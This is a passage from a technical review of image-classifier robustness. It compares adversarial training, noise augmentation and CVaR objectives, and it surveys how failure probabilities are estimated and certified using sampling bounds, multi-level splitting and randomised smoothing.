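In the small example, C occurs only in class 1 on the left side of an image. It has two synonyms, c b and a c, and each pair of letters can occupy its four positions in four ways. In any patch on the left, all eight resulting patterns indicate class 1, whether they differ by a synonym or by a displacement. A network that groups patterns by their relation to the label will therefore learn to ignore both differences at once, when it has enough examples to distinguish that relation from chance. It can then treat C as a single symbol, which makes the next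 level easier to learn.

Tomasini and Wyart support this argument with a calculation for a simplified locally connected network, which can group equivalent patterns in a single training step. The argument requires the patterns to be correlated with the label. Some rules remove all such correlations, and the number of examples needed to learn those rules would grow exponentially with the size of the image.

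In the stripe model, insensitivity itself reduces the error, but in the hierarchical model, accuracy and insensitivity to displacement both come from learning which patterns represent the same feature. Making a network insensitive to displacement by other means would help only to a limited extent. In the example with L = 3, the network would need about 10,000 examples even if the data had no empty positions, because it would still have to learn the synonyms. This fits Petrini's finding that training on smooth deformations improved accuracy no more than standard augmentation did.

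Two observations on real images fit the hierarchical model less well. First, the displacement sensitivity itself falls in the model as the training set grows, but on real images D_f sometimes rose with more data, and only R_f was closely related to the error on CIFAR-10. Tomasini and Wyart did not measure the response to noise, so their model does not explain this. Second, fully connected networks also became insensitive to displacements in the synthetic data, but their R_f rose during training on photographs. Petrini and colleagues suggest that such networks would need huge sets of photographs to bring R_f below 1, which could reconcile the two results.

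### Tests on real images and text

The hierarchical model predicts that networks trained on real images should become accurate, insensitive to deformations and insensitive to synonyms at about the same training-set size. Tomasini and Wyart could not test the prediction about synonyms because they had no way to replace a small part of a photograph with an equivalent one, such as one kind of dog's ear with another. They suggested using a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. Adding a little noise to a photograph and then removing it changes small details, and adding more changes larger parts. They also suggested replacing words in a text with actual synonyms.

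Later work has tested other predictions of hierarchical models. In *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025) predicted that diffusion models learn small-scale rules first and need more examples for each higher level. They confirmed this on synthetic data without empty positions, then trained a text model on up to about 10 billion tokens (word fragments). After 1 billion tokens, the model combined words correctly over short stretches but did not write coherent sentences. With more training, words further apart in the generated text became correlated.

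Favero and colleagues trained a diffusion model on small ImageNet pictures and used the internal layers of a ResNet18 to compare its output with real photographs. The generated images first matched the photographs in the early layers, which respond to local detail, and only later in the deeper ones. This supports the idea that real images have a hierarchical structure, but it is weaker evidence about classifiers. The classifiers of Tomasini and Wyart learned all levels at about the same training-set size, rather than one after another. Favero and colleagues also measured insensitivity to synonyms only on synthetic data, as did *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025). In that work, a diffusion model's sensitivity to synonyms fell level by level as the training set grew.

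Two papers support the theory, though neither tests it on real data. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) proves that a deep convolutional network can learn the version without empty positions from about m^L examples. In *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026) allow each symbol to expand into either two or three others. A feature's position then depends on the lengths of the expansions before it, so a network has to infer where each feature begins and ends. Convolutional networks and transformers both needed about as many examples as the theory predicted.

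These models leave out much of the variety in real data. In the data of Parley and colleagues, every word is the same number of levels below the class label, but in a real sentence, some phrases contain many others and some contain none. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) points out that the basic hierarchical model also makes all expansions equally likely, so no image is rarer than another. In real photographs, some versions of a feature are much rarer than others, and a network may learn to recognise the common ones long before it has seen enough of the rare ones.

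## Does training against one kind of perturbation protect against the other?

Training on worst-case pixel perturbations (adversarial training) also makes a network more resistant to random pixel noise, but training on random noise gives almost no protection against attacks. Adversarially trained networks also make more errors on unperturbed images, and when noise is weak, this loss of accuracy outweighs the gain in noise resistance. Adversarial training has mixed results against fog, blur and other changes that don't resemble pixel noise.

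### Between the average and the maximum

Random augmentation minimises the average loss over random perturbations:

minimise over θ: E [ average over δ drawn from ω of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Adversarial training puts the maximum over Δ in place of the average, and several methods use a quantity between the two. Suppose that ten random perturbations of one image produce these losses:

0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 1.8, 4.0.

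The mean is 0.8 and the maximum is 4.0. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the mean of the worst fraction ρ of the losses. For ρ = 20% it is the mean of the worst two of the ten losses, (1.8 + 4.0)/2 = 2.9. For ρ = 100% it is the ordinary mean, and as ρ shrinks towards zero it approaches the maximum, ignoring perturbations that have probability zero.

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, used CVaR to train classifiers that are right under most perturbations rather than all. They wanted to minimise a quantile, the smallest number that at most a share ρ of the losses exceed. In the example it is 0.6, because only 1.8 and 4.0 are larger. The quantile is hard to minimise by gradient methods, so they minimised CVaR instead. CVaR is never smaller than the quantile, so a low CVaR guarantees a low quantile. But CVaR depends only on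 the worst fifth of the losses, which the quantile ignores.

The training algorithm relies on another way of writing CVaR:

CVaR = minimum over a of [ a + (average of max(L − a, 0)) / ρ ].

With a = 0.6, two losses exceed a, by 1.2 and 3.4. The excess averaged over all ten is 0.46, which gives 0.6 + 0.46/0.2 = 2.9, as before. A poor choice such as a = 0 gives 4.0. For each image, the algorithm draws random perturbations, adjusts a in a few small steps, and then changes the network's weights to reduce the losses above a. Perturbations with losses below a don't affect that update.

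Rice and colleagues keep every loss but let the large ones count for more. They raise each loss to a power q, take the average, and then take the qth root:

(average of L^q)^(1/q).

This power mean equals the ordinary mean at q = 1 and approaches the maximum as q grows. In the example it is 1.42 at q = 2 and 3.18 at q = 10.

For large q, a few random draws give a poor estimate, because the average depends almost entirely on rare perturbations with high losses. Rice and colleagues therefore draw perturbations with probability proportional to ω(δ)L^t and raise t in equal steps from 0 to q. At t = 0, the ten perturbations in the example are equally likely. At t = 2, the one with loss 4.0 has a probability of 80%. The estimate is the geometric mean of the losses of all the perturbations drawn. This works because the logarithm of the average of L^t grows with t at a rate equal to the mean of log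 L under the sampling distribution at that t. Averaging this rate over t from 0 to q gives the logarithm of the power mean.

The sampler uses gradients of the loss to find harmful perturbations, so it is much more accurate than sampling without gradients when q is large. But it needs many passes through the network for each image, so using it in training takes a lot of computation.

A third family uses the soft maximum, (1/t) log(average of exp(tL)), which also moves from the mean to the maximum as t grows. The table compares these quantities on the ten losses and shows how each would change if the largest loss were 8.0 instead of 4.0.

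| Quantity | Largest loss 4.0 | Largest loss 8.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (random augmentation) | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Quantile, ρ = 20% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Power mean, q = 2 | 1.42 | 2.61 |
| Soft maximum, t = 1 | 1.96 | 5.70 |
| CVaR, ρ = 20% | 2.90 | 4.90 |
| Maximum of the ten | 4.00 | 8.00 |

Even the method in the last row is milder than adversarial training, which searches all of Δ and usually finds a much higher loss than the worst of ten random draws.

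### Good under noise, helpless under attack

Robey and colleagues compared these objectives on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255 per value. For the random tests, they drew 100 samples of uniform noise per image. The fourth column gives the share of images that the network classified correctly on at least 99% of the draws.

| Training | No perturbation | Random noise | Correct on at least 99% of draws | PGD attack |
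|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.38% | 91.31% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Random augmentation | 94.21% | 91.15% | 79.19% | 1.08% |
| Power mean | 85.07% | 84.41% | 74.76% | 3.24% |
| CVaR | 93.82% | 93.77% | 88.55% | 0.71% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.38% | 84.15% | 82.32% | 47.07% |

CVaR training almost removed the loss of accuracy under noise and lowered accuracy on unperturbed images by only half a percentage point. The resulting network was as vulnerable to attack as the standard one. Training with the power mean did badly on nearly every measure, perhaps because its sampler needs careful tuning. On MNIST, CVaR training did give some protection against attack: accuracy under PGD was 26.03%, compared with 0.01% for standard training and 94.45% for adversarial training.

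The flat-boundary calculation from the section on random noise explains why training against attacks protects against noise much more than the reverse. Uniform noise within 8/255 has a standard deviation of about 0.018 along any given direction. If it causes errors 1% of the time, a flat boundary lies 2.33 standard deviations from the image, an ℓ2 distance of about 0.04. Training on noise could cut the error rate to one in a million by moving the boundary to only 4.75 standard deviations, or about 0.09. An attack within the same 8/255 limit can move the image by up to 1.74, so it still crosses the boundary easily.

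CVaR has the same problem, because its worst perturbations are chosen from random draws, which seldom point towards the boundary. Conversely, noise of this size should never cross a flat boundary that the attack cannot reach, given the factor of 77 calculated earlier.

### Is robustness to noise free?

Zhang and colleagues used PRBench, a benchmark of 229 networks covering seven datasets and ten network designs, to compare standard training, six forms of adversarial training and several methods designed to improve probabilistic robustness. The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last two columns show the benchmark's robustness score, which is the average probability that a correctly classified image stays correctly classified under uniform noise. A noise radius of 0.03 is close to the usual 8/255, and 0.12 is four times as large.

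| Training | No perturbation | PGD attack | Carlini–Wagner attack | Score at 0.03 | Score at 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.05% | 0.02% | 99.12% | 70.48% |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 33.45% | 0.00% | 98.67% | 68.27% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 49.46% | 49.18% | 99.63% | 94.85% |

The CVaR network seems fairly robust under PGD but fails on every image under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which directly compares the network's scores for the correct and rival labels instead of raising the usual loss. PGD evidently missed errors, so the 33.45% accuracy under PGD is a poor measure of worst-case accuracy.

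Adversarial training has the highest robustness score at both radii. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it improves probabilistic robustness "for free". They suggest, as a bold hypothesis, that there may be little practical need for separate methods. They found the same advantage under Gaussian noise and under Laplace noise, which has heavier tails.

However, the score counts only images that the network classified correctly before any noise was added, so it leaves out the 16.17% of unperturbed images that the adversarially trained network gets wrong. Multiplying the score by the accuracy on unperturbed images accounts for them. The next table shows the result for several networks, including one trained on Gaussian noise and one trained with KL-PGD, a variant of adversarial training in which the attack searches for the perturbation that most changes the predicted probabilities.

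| Training | Radius 0.03 | Radius 0.08 | Radius 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.6% | 72.3% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 93.3% | 85.6% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 92.8% | 89.8% | 79.6% |
| CVaR | 88.7% | 78.9% | 61.4% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| Adversarial (KL-PGD) | 87.2% | 85.7% | 82.9% |

These products count every image misclassified without noise as misclassified with noise too. Noise occasionally corrects such an error, so the true accuracies may be slightly higher. Robey and colleagues measured accuracy under noise directly at 8/255, using all the images, and got nearly the same results, 91.31% for standard training and 84.15% for adversarial training.

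At 0.03, the standard network makes about 7 errors per 100 noisy images and the PGD-trained network makes about 16. Adversarial training prevents some errors that noise would cause, but it adds more errors unrelated to noise. By 0.08 the PGD-trained network makes fewer errors than the standard one, and at 0.12 its accuracy is 35 points higher.

Standard training is also a weak baseline. The network trained on Gaussian noise beats the PGD-trained one at 0.03 and 0.08 and matches it at 0.12, without using an attack during training. Adversarial training does better in stronger noise. When the test noise is Gaussian with a scale of 0.12, the PGD-trained network classifies 76.7% of all images correctly, compared with 65.8% for the Gaussian-trained one.

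Zhang and colleagues deliberately leave out the misclassified images because, they argue, a network that persists in a wrong answer is not meaningfully robust. But the score uses the correct label, so a persistently wrong answer would already score zero, like the misclassified cat in the first section. Leaving those images out helps whichever network makes the most errors on unperturbed images.

The choice also explains much of the disagreement with Robey and colleagues, who found CVaR clearly better than adversarial training on the share of images that are correct on at least 99% of draws. In PRBench, CVaR scores 92.56% on this measure and adversarial training scores 98.01%. When these scores are multiplied by ordinary accuracy, CVaR is slightly ahead, 83.2% to 82.2%. The remaining difference is mostly because the CVaR network in PRBench had an ordinary accuracy four points lower than the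 one Robey and colleagues trained.

Adversarial training is also slower. An epoch, one pass through the training images, took 30 seconds with PGD, 3 seconds with standard or uniform-noise training, and 61 seconds with CVaR. Adversarially trained networks also tend to fit their training images much better than new ones. Under uniform noise at 0.03, the gap between training and test images was 11.40 points for PGD training, 6.24 for standard training and 3.90 for CVaR. (These gaps must count all images, because a test score of 99.63% can be at most 0.37 points below the training score.) Zhang and colleagues prove a looser bound on this gap for adversarial training. They attribute this to a less smooth training loss, since the worst perturbation can change abruptly when the weights change.

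The loss of accuracy on unperturbed images varies with the training method. KL-PGD training gave 87.55% accuracy on unperturbed images and 44.77% under AutoAttack, compared with 83.83% and 46.34% for PGD training.

### Probabilistic Adversarial Training

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, try to raise probabilistic robustness with training examples that resemble attacks. Their theory rests on a bound that is simple once one ignores its original notation. As explained earlier, every error has a cross-entropy loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If R is the average loss over random perturbations of an image, then

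probability of an error ≤ R / 0.69.

An average loss of 0.07 guarantees that the network is correct about 90% of the time. The paper expresses the bound using a measure of the distance between two probability distributions, one concentrated near the image and the other where the loss is high. Increasing this distance lowers R.

Lowering R is exactly what random augmentation does, so the bound alone gives no reason to prefer a new method. What differs is the choice of training examples. Each one starts as an image of random pixel values, x′, and takes 100 steps that reduce

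0.3 ‖x′ − x‖₂² − 0.42 L(x′, y),

with a little random noise added at every step. The first term pulls x′ towards the original image x, and the second pushes it towards a high loss. In theory, the procedure samples from a whole distribution of harmful perturbations. In the experiments, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.001 per step, while the step size of 0.3 would call for about 0.77 to sample from that distribution. The procedure is thus much closer to an ordinary attack that has a penalty on distance instead of a fixed limit.

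The network then trains on a weighted average of the losses in each batch, with weights proportional to exp(−0.001L), where L is an example's loss. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir say that these weights stop the network from concentrating on extreme examples. But the factor of 0.001 is so small that an example with a loss of 5 still gets 99.5% of the weight of one with a loss of 0.

The table gives their results for a ResNet-18. The attack is PGD within 8/255, and the last two columns give the robustness score under noise at scales of 0.1 and 0.2.

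| Images and training | No perturbation | PGD attack | Score at 0.1 | Score at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 93.75% | 0.00% | 49.82% | 16.36% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial (PGD) | 82.00% | 45.80% | 95.26% | 77.03% |
| CIFAR-10, probabilistic | 82.44% | 32.53% | 95.53% | 80.62% |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 74.61% | 0.00% | 27.45% | 7.08% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial (PGD) | 54.50% | 22.48% | 89.27% | 46.90% |
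| CIFAR-100, probabilistic | 53.54% | 17.50% | 90.77% | 59.78% |

On CIFAR-100 the scores far exceed the network's ordinary accuracy, so they must again leave out images that the network gets wrong without noise. At a noise scale of 0.2, multiplying each score by the ordinary accuracy gives 66.5% for the new method and 63.2% for PGD training on CIFAR-10, and 32.0% and 25.6% on CIFAR-100. At a scale of 0.1 the two methods are within a point of each other on both datasets. The new method thus helps noticeably only in heavy noise, and it loses 13 points under attack on CIFAR-10 and 5 on CIFAR-100.

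A more likely cause of the lost accuracy under attack than the weights is that the training examples limit the ℓ2 distance, while the attack limits the ℓ∞ distance. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir attribute the loss to the weights, which put less emphasis on the worst case, but their ablation contradicts this. Without the weights, the CIFAR-10 network had 32.15% accuracy under PGD, slightly lower than with them.

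Evidence that the weights improve robustness to noise is also weak. On CIFAR-100, they raised the score at 0.2 from 63.98% to 67.12% for a wide ResNet, but the score for the ResNet-18 fell from 59.83% to 59.78%. The results don't include the variation in scores between training runs, so the larger difference could be due to chance.

The comparison also omits training on Gaussian noise, the obvious alternative that takes less compute. PRBench allows a rough check, although the two sets of experiments differ in their training details. At a scale of 0.1, its Gaussian-trained ResNet-18 classifies 77.8% of noisy CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 78.8% for Probabilistic Adversarial Training. At 0.12, the figures are 65.8% and 77.0%, a clear advantage for the newer method. But Probabilistic Adversarial Training takes about seven minutes per epoch on one high-end graphics card, or nearly 12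 hours for the full 100 epochs.

### Fog, blur and other common corruptions

All these experiments add independent noise to each pixel, which belongs to the same family of changes as the attacks. Robustness could carry over less well to the weather effects, blurs and digital distortions in Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmarks, CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which apply 15 types of corruption to the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images.

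Adversarial training can improve performance on CIFAR-10-C. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) cites an earlier finding that networks Mądry and colleagues trained against ℓ∞ perturbations did better on this benchmark than a standard network. It also found that plain adversarial training could match a version with specially adapted normalisation layers.

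*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reached the opposite conclusion on ImageNet-C. Ordinary ℓ∞ adversarial training made all the tested networks less accurate on corrupted images, in some cases much less, and accuracy fell most on images with fog or reduced contrast. Results on a corrupted version of MNIST were similar. Training on universal perturbations, where one adversarial pattern is used on many images, raised average accuracy on ImageNet-C slightly but lowered it severely on some corruptions.

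The training radius may account for part of the disagreement. *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) trained CIFAR-10 networks of two designs at a range of radii and tested them on CIFAR-10-C. For both designs, networks trained at a radius of 2 did best on average, followed by those trained at 1 and 4. The usual radius is 8 on the same 256-level scale. Adversarial training at a small radius seems to help more with corruptions than training at a large one, which fits the PRBench results at weak noise, where the loss of ordinary accuracy outweighed the gain in resistance.

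Fog and contrast change an image across broad areas, at low spatial frequencies, while attacks on ordinary networks tend to use fine detail. Adversarial training makes a network rely less on fine detail, and so more on the broad patterns that fog obscures. This shift, rather than the radius, explains why fog and contrast are the worst cases. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) also found that PGD-trained networks became less robust to low-frequency corruptions such as contrast.

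Training on random perturbations has a similar limitation. In the same study, several ResNet50s trained on selected corruptions from ImageNet-C, with the type and severity drawn at random for each image. With some exceptions, they became robust only to those corruptions. A network trained on one family of typical perturbations can therefore still fail on another.

### A change that helps one test and harms the other

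Some changes to a network improve its accuracy on corrupted images and make attacks easier. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, found such a trade-off by controlling how strongly individual units respond to particular classes. For each unit they calculated

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

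where μ_max is its average response to the class it prefers and μ_rest is its average response to the other classes. A unit that responds with 6 to dogs and 2 on average to everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. It would have a selectivity of 0 if it responded equally to every class, and 1 if it responded only to dogs. They added the average selectivity to the training loss, multiplied by a positive or negative factor, so that training would lower or raise it.

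Lower selectivity raised a ResNet18's average accuracy on corrupted Tiny ImageNet images from 13.5% to 17.0%, and it helped with all 15 corruptions. It also lowered accuracy under FGSM and PGD attacks. Higher selectivity raised accuracy under these attacks but either didn't change or reduced accuracy on corrupted images. The results were similar for a ResNet50 and for a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10.

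The researchers changed selectivity directly, so this is better evidence of a trade-off than a correlation across existing networks would be. But adversarial training at a small radius can improve both kinds of robustness on CIFAR-10, so the trade-off is not inevitable. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that when many units help recognise every class, random damage to any one unit matters less, but an attacker has more units to exploit.

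### Training on adversarial deformations

For rotations and shifts, training on the most harmful of ten random draws improved accuracy in both the typical and the worst case, as described earlier. Training against pixel attacks protects less reliably against free deformations. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* describes an earlier study in which ℓp adversarial training sometimes protected networks against adversarial elastic deformations and JPEG compression, but could also make a network more vulnerable to other kinds of perturbation.

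In *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation*, Zhou, Toussaint and colleagues (2026) trained SAM2, a model that outlines an object after a user clicks on it, directly on adversarial deformations. One network takes the image and computes a displacement for every pixel, up to a fixed limit, and another changes the colours of objects. Each training step updates these two networks to raise the loss and SAM2 to lower it, so the method doesn't need a repeated search like PGD. The same deformation is applied to the correct outline, so the label still matches the deformed image.

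The researchers trained on frames from one collection of videos and tested on 23 other datasets, including street scenes, scientific images and photos of underwater rubbish. They did not deform the test images, so the scores measure how well the model performs on unfamiliar pictures. All the versions in the table use the same modified SAM2. A higher score means the outlines match the correct ones more closely.

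| Perturbations added in training | Average score on 23 datasets |
|---|---|
| None | 79.9 |
| PGD on pixel values | 79.9 |
| Adversarial deformations | 80.4 |
| Adversarial colour changes | 80.7 |
| Random noise | 80.8 |
| Adversarial deformations and colour changes | 81.6 |

Training on pixel attacks brought no improvement, and training on adversarial deformations alone helped less than training on random noise. Combining deformations with colour changes worked best, improving results by 1.7 points over training without perturbations. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is because the two attacks expose different weaknesses, one in how the model uses shape and the other in how it uses texture.

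## How can a failure probability be measured, and when is it enough?

Testers can put an upper limit on a failure probability by counting errors under random perturbations, but they need more draws to establish a smaller limit. For rarer failures, they can use multi-level splitting, which reaches a rare event through a series of common ones. Randomised smoothing turns accuracy under random noise into a worst-case guarantee, though only for an averaged version of the network. Whether a small failure probability is acceptable depends on how often the system runs, which inputs it receives and who chooses them.

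### What a run without failures establishes

Suppose a network makes no errors in n independent draws. Its failure probability p may still be above zero, since by the repeated-draw formula it would pass them all with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With no failures in n = 3,000 draws, the bound is 0.0998%. A single failure raises it to 0.16%. When there are no failures, the bound is approximately 3/n, so a bound of one in a million takes about three million draws, and one in a billion takes about three billion.

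A tester who repeats this for many images will be wrong about some of them. If 10,000 images all had a failure probability just above 0.1%, about 500 of them would still pass 3,000 draws. To be 95% sure about all 10,000 images at once, the tester can allow each image an error chance of 0.05/10,000 instead of 0.05. With 3,000 draws per image, the bound on each image's failure probability is then about 0.41%.

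What the bound covers also depends on whether the draws use the same image. Perturbing one image 3,000 times bounds the failure probability for that image only. Perturbing each of 3,000 randomly chosen images once bounds the average failure probability over images, from which little can be concluded about any one of them.

In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) use sampling to find a different kind of 95% bound. They add Gaussian noise to a whole test set, calculate the average error, and repeat this to find the level that the average stays below in 95% of cases. This bound is useful for measuring typical performance, but a rare failure hardly affects it. In their test on 1,000 MNIST images, the error score was 0.0137 without noise. If noise turned one image from perfectly right to completely wrong, the score would rise by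 only 0.001.

### Multi-level splitting

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimate failure probabilities that are too small to measure by plain sampling. Their method uses the network's scores, which show how close each perturbation comes to causing an error. Let s be the highest score of any rival label minus the score of the original label. It is negative while the prediction holds, and an error occurs when it reaches zero. For uniform noise, the method works as follows.

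1. Draw N random perturbations and calculate s for each. Webb and colleagues mostly used N = 10,000.
2. Find the level that the top tenth of the values reach. A random perturbation reaches this level with a probability of about 0.1.
3. Discard the other nine tenths, and copy the survivors at random until there are N perturbations again.
4. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the allowed set or takes s back below the level. This spreads the copies out over the region above the level.
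5. Find the level that the top tenth of the new values reach, and repeat steps 3 and 4. Once at least a tenth of the perturbations cause errors, record their share and stop.
6. Multiply the shares from all the rounds.

If five rounds each give a share of 0.1 and the sixth gives 0.3, the failure probability is 0.1⁵ × 0.3, or three in a million.

Splitting has little advantage over plain sampling for moderately rare failures. With 10,000 copies and 1,000 steps each, every round of moves takes ten million runs of the network, so the example takes about fifty million. Plain sampling with the same number of runs would find about 150 failures, enough for a decent estimate. But for each further factor of ten in rarity, splitting needs only one more round, while plain sampling needs ten times as many draws. At a probability of one in a trillion, splitting would take about 110 million runs, while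 plain sampling would take a trillion on average to find a single failure.

Webb and colleagues tested the method on a safety-critical task, predicting whether two cars will collide. The network takes six numbers describing the cars' paths and is small enough for exact verification. Earlier researchers had specified 500 properties that the network should satisfy over given ranges of inputs. Exact methods had shown that the network violates 172 of them for at least one input and satisfies the other 328 for all inputs. Splitting classified all 500 correctly. Ten billion uniform random draws per property found no violation for eight of the 172, so a tester relying on them would have wrongly judged those eight satisfied. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for the random draws.

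The method also works on larger networks. Its estimates agreed with plain sampling on a CIFAR-100 image classifier with about two million weights. Each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes and covered one image at one noise level.

Any error that splitting finds is real, but finding none does not prove that none exists. The copies move towards higher values of s, so they can miss a small group of failures surrounded by perturbations with low values of s. The method also needs a stopping point, since it would otherwise run forever on a network with no failures. In one MNIST experiment, Webb and colleagues treated any probability below about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ as zero.

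Even that threshold is too high to rule out an attack. If a flat decision boundary lies halfway between a CIFAR-10 image and the edge of the ball of allowed perturbations, a random draw from the ball crosses the boundary with a probability below 10⁻¹⁹⁰, according to the bound of Sutton and colleagues. Splitting would estimate this probability as zero, but an attacker could cross the boundary using only half the permitted distance. Webb and colleagues accept that the distance to the nearest error may matter more than the frequency of errors when there is an effective adversary.

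### A worst-case guarantee from random noise

Networks trained with random noise added to their inputs can be very accurate under noise and still fail under almost every attack. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed how to turn such a network, called the base classifier, into a smoothed classifier with a worst-case guarantee. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the base classifier on them, and returns the most frequent label.

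Let p_A be the probability that the base classifier gives a noisy copy the most frequent label, and suppose it is above one half. The smoothed classifier then returns the same label for every image within an ℓ2 distance of

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

To see why, suppose an attacker moves the image by δ. The noisy copies move with it, and the base classifier may give more of them a different label. For a given p_A, the most harmful arrangement is a flat boundary at right angles to δ. The share of copies that keep the original label then falls to

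Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

If δ is shorter than R, this share is above one half, so the most frequent label cannot change. The same formula appeared earlier as an estimate of the distance to the nearest error. That estimate assumed that the network's boundary was flat. The guarantee here holds for any shape of the base classifier's boundary, because a flat boundary is the worst case.

Suppose σ = 0.25 and the base classifier gives the same label to 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies. Sampling error means that p_A could be slightly below 99%. Its lower bound at 99.9% confidence is about 98.9%, so

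R = 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.989) = 0.25 × 2.29 = 0.57.

An attacker within this radius could change a single pixel value by 0.57, or a thousand values by about 0.018 each, nearly five steps on the 256-level scale. If the attacker spread the change evenly over all 150,528 values of an ImageNet image, each would change by less than half a step. The radius is also much smaller than the typical length of the noise, which is 97.

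Cohen and colleagues reported these results on ImageNet in 2019, using the best noise level for each radius.

| Noise, σ | Accuracy without perturbation | Certified ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

More noise allows a larger radius but destroys more of the image, so accuracy without any attack also falls.

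The number of noisy copies drawn also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the lower bound on p_A is 99.993%, which gives a radius of only 3.8σ. A radius of 5σ would take about 24 million draws. Certifying one ImageNet image with 100,000 draws took 110 seconds.

Prediction takes much less computation, because 100 draws are often enough to identify the most frequent label. Prediction with 100 draws took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier gave no answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 draws, it gave no answer for 1%. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius cannot change the true majority, but may be able to bring the vote close enough to a tie that the classifier often gives no answer.

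The certificate does not cover the base classifier run once on the original image, so a developer who certifies the smoothed classifier and then deploys the base classifier to save time has no guarantee.

### Certificates for rotations and deformations

A rotation or shift can change many pixel values by far more than these ℓ2 radii allow. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) therefore randomises the transformation itself. To certify shifts, it moves the image by random Gaussian distances and takes the most frequent label. A shift of 3 pixels followed by one of 4 has the same effect as a shift of 7, as long as mirrored parts of the image fill the empty border. The proof for pixel noise then also applies to shifts, with the radius now a shift distance in pixels. If σ were 10 pixels and p_A 99%, the certificate would cover every shift of up to 23 pixels.

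Rotations do not combine exactly, because the software interpolates pixel values after each one. Two rotations of 15° therefore give a slightly different picture from one of 30°. Li and colleagues deal with this in three steps.

1. Rotate the image to a fine grid of angles.
2. Use Gaussian pixel noise to certify an ℓ2 radius around each rotated image.
3. Calculate how far any image at an angle between grid points can be from the nearest image on the grid.

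If that distance is always smaller than the certified radius, no angle in the range can change the label. This method rules out failures between grid points, which the grid search of Engstrom and colleagues could miss. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues used 556 angles, with 200 finer steps between neighbouring angles to bound the distance.

The table gives their results on 500 images per dataset. "Under attack" refers to two attacks that search for harmful transformations.

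| Transformation | Images | TSS, certified | TSS, under attack | Ordinary network, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts up to 20 pixels | CIFAR-10 | 80.8% | 86.0% | 4.2% |
| Shifts up to 100 pixels | ImageNet | 50.0% | 69.2% | 46.2% |
| Rotations up to 30° | CIFAR-10 | 63.6% | 69.4% | 21.4% |
| Rotations up to 30° | ImageNet | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Scaling up to 30% | CIFAR-10 | 58.8% | 67.0% | 51.2% |
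| Scaling up to 30% | ImageNet | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

The true worst-case accuracy of TSS lies between its two columns, apart from a 0.1% chance of error in each certificate. On CIFAR-10, TSS was much more accurate under attack than the ordinary network for shifts and rotations. On ImageNet, it was hardly better for rotations and 13 points worse for scaling. Its main benefit there is that it has certificates, without which the attacks may have missed some of the ordinary network's failures.

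Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2021), in *DeformRS*, extend smoothing to a wider range of deformations. For rotations, they draw angles uniformly between −λ and λ and certify every angle up to

λ(p_A − p_B),

where p_B is the probability of the second most frequent label. With λ = 36°, p_A = 90% and p_B = 10%, the certificate covers rotations of up to 29°. DeformRS certified 91.8% of CIFAR-10 images for rotations of up to 10°, compared with 70.6% for TSS, and 39% of ImageNet images.

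The two guarantees cover different attackers, which probably explains part of the difference. In DeformRS, the attacker changes the angle, and the software applies that angle and the random one in a single rotation of the original image. If the attacker instead supplies an already rotated image, the random rotation interpolates it a second time, which only the TSS guarantee accounts for.

DeformRS also certifies smooth deformations built from a few broad waves. With eight coefficients, as many as the maximum-entropy ensemble has at c = 3, it certified about 90% of MNIST images and 80% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.2. This radius applies to the coefficients and is hard to translate into pixels, so Alfarra and colleagues show examples instead. The deformations look like different handwriting on MNIST and ripples on CIFAR-10.

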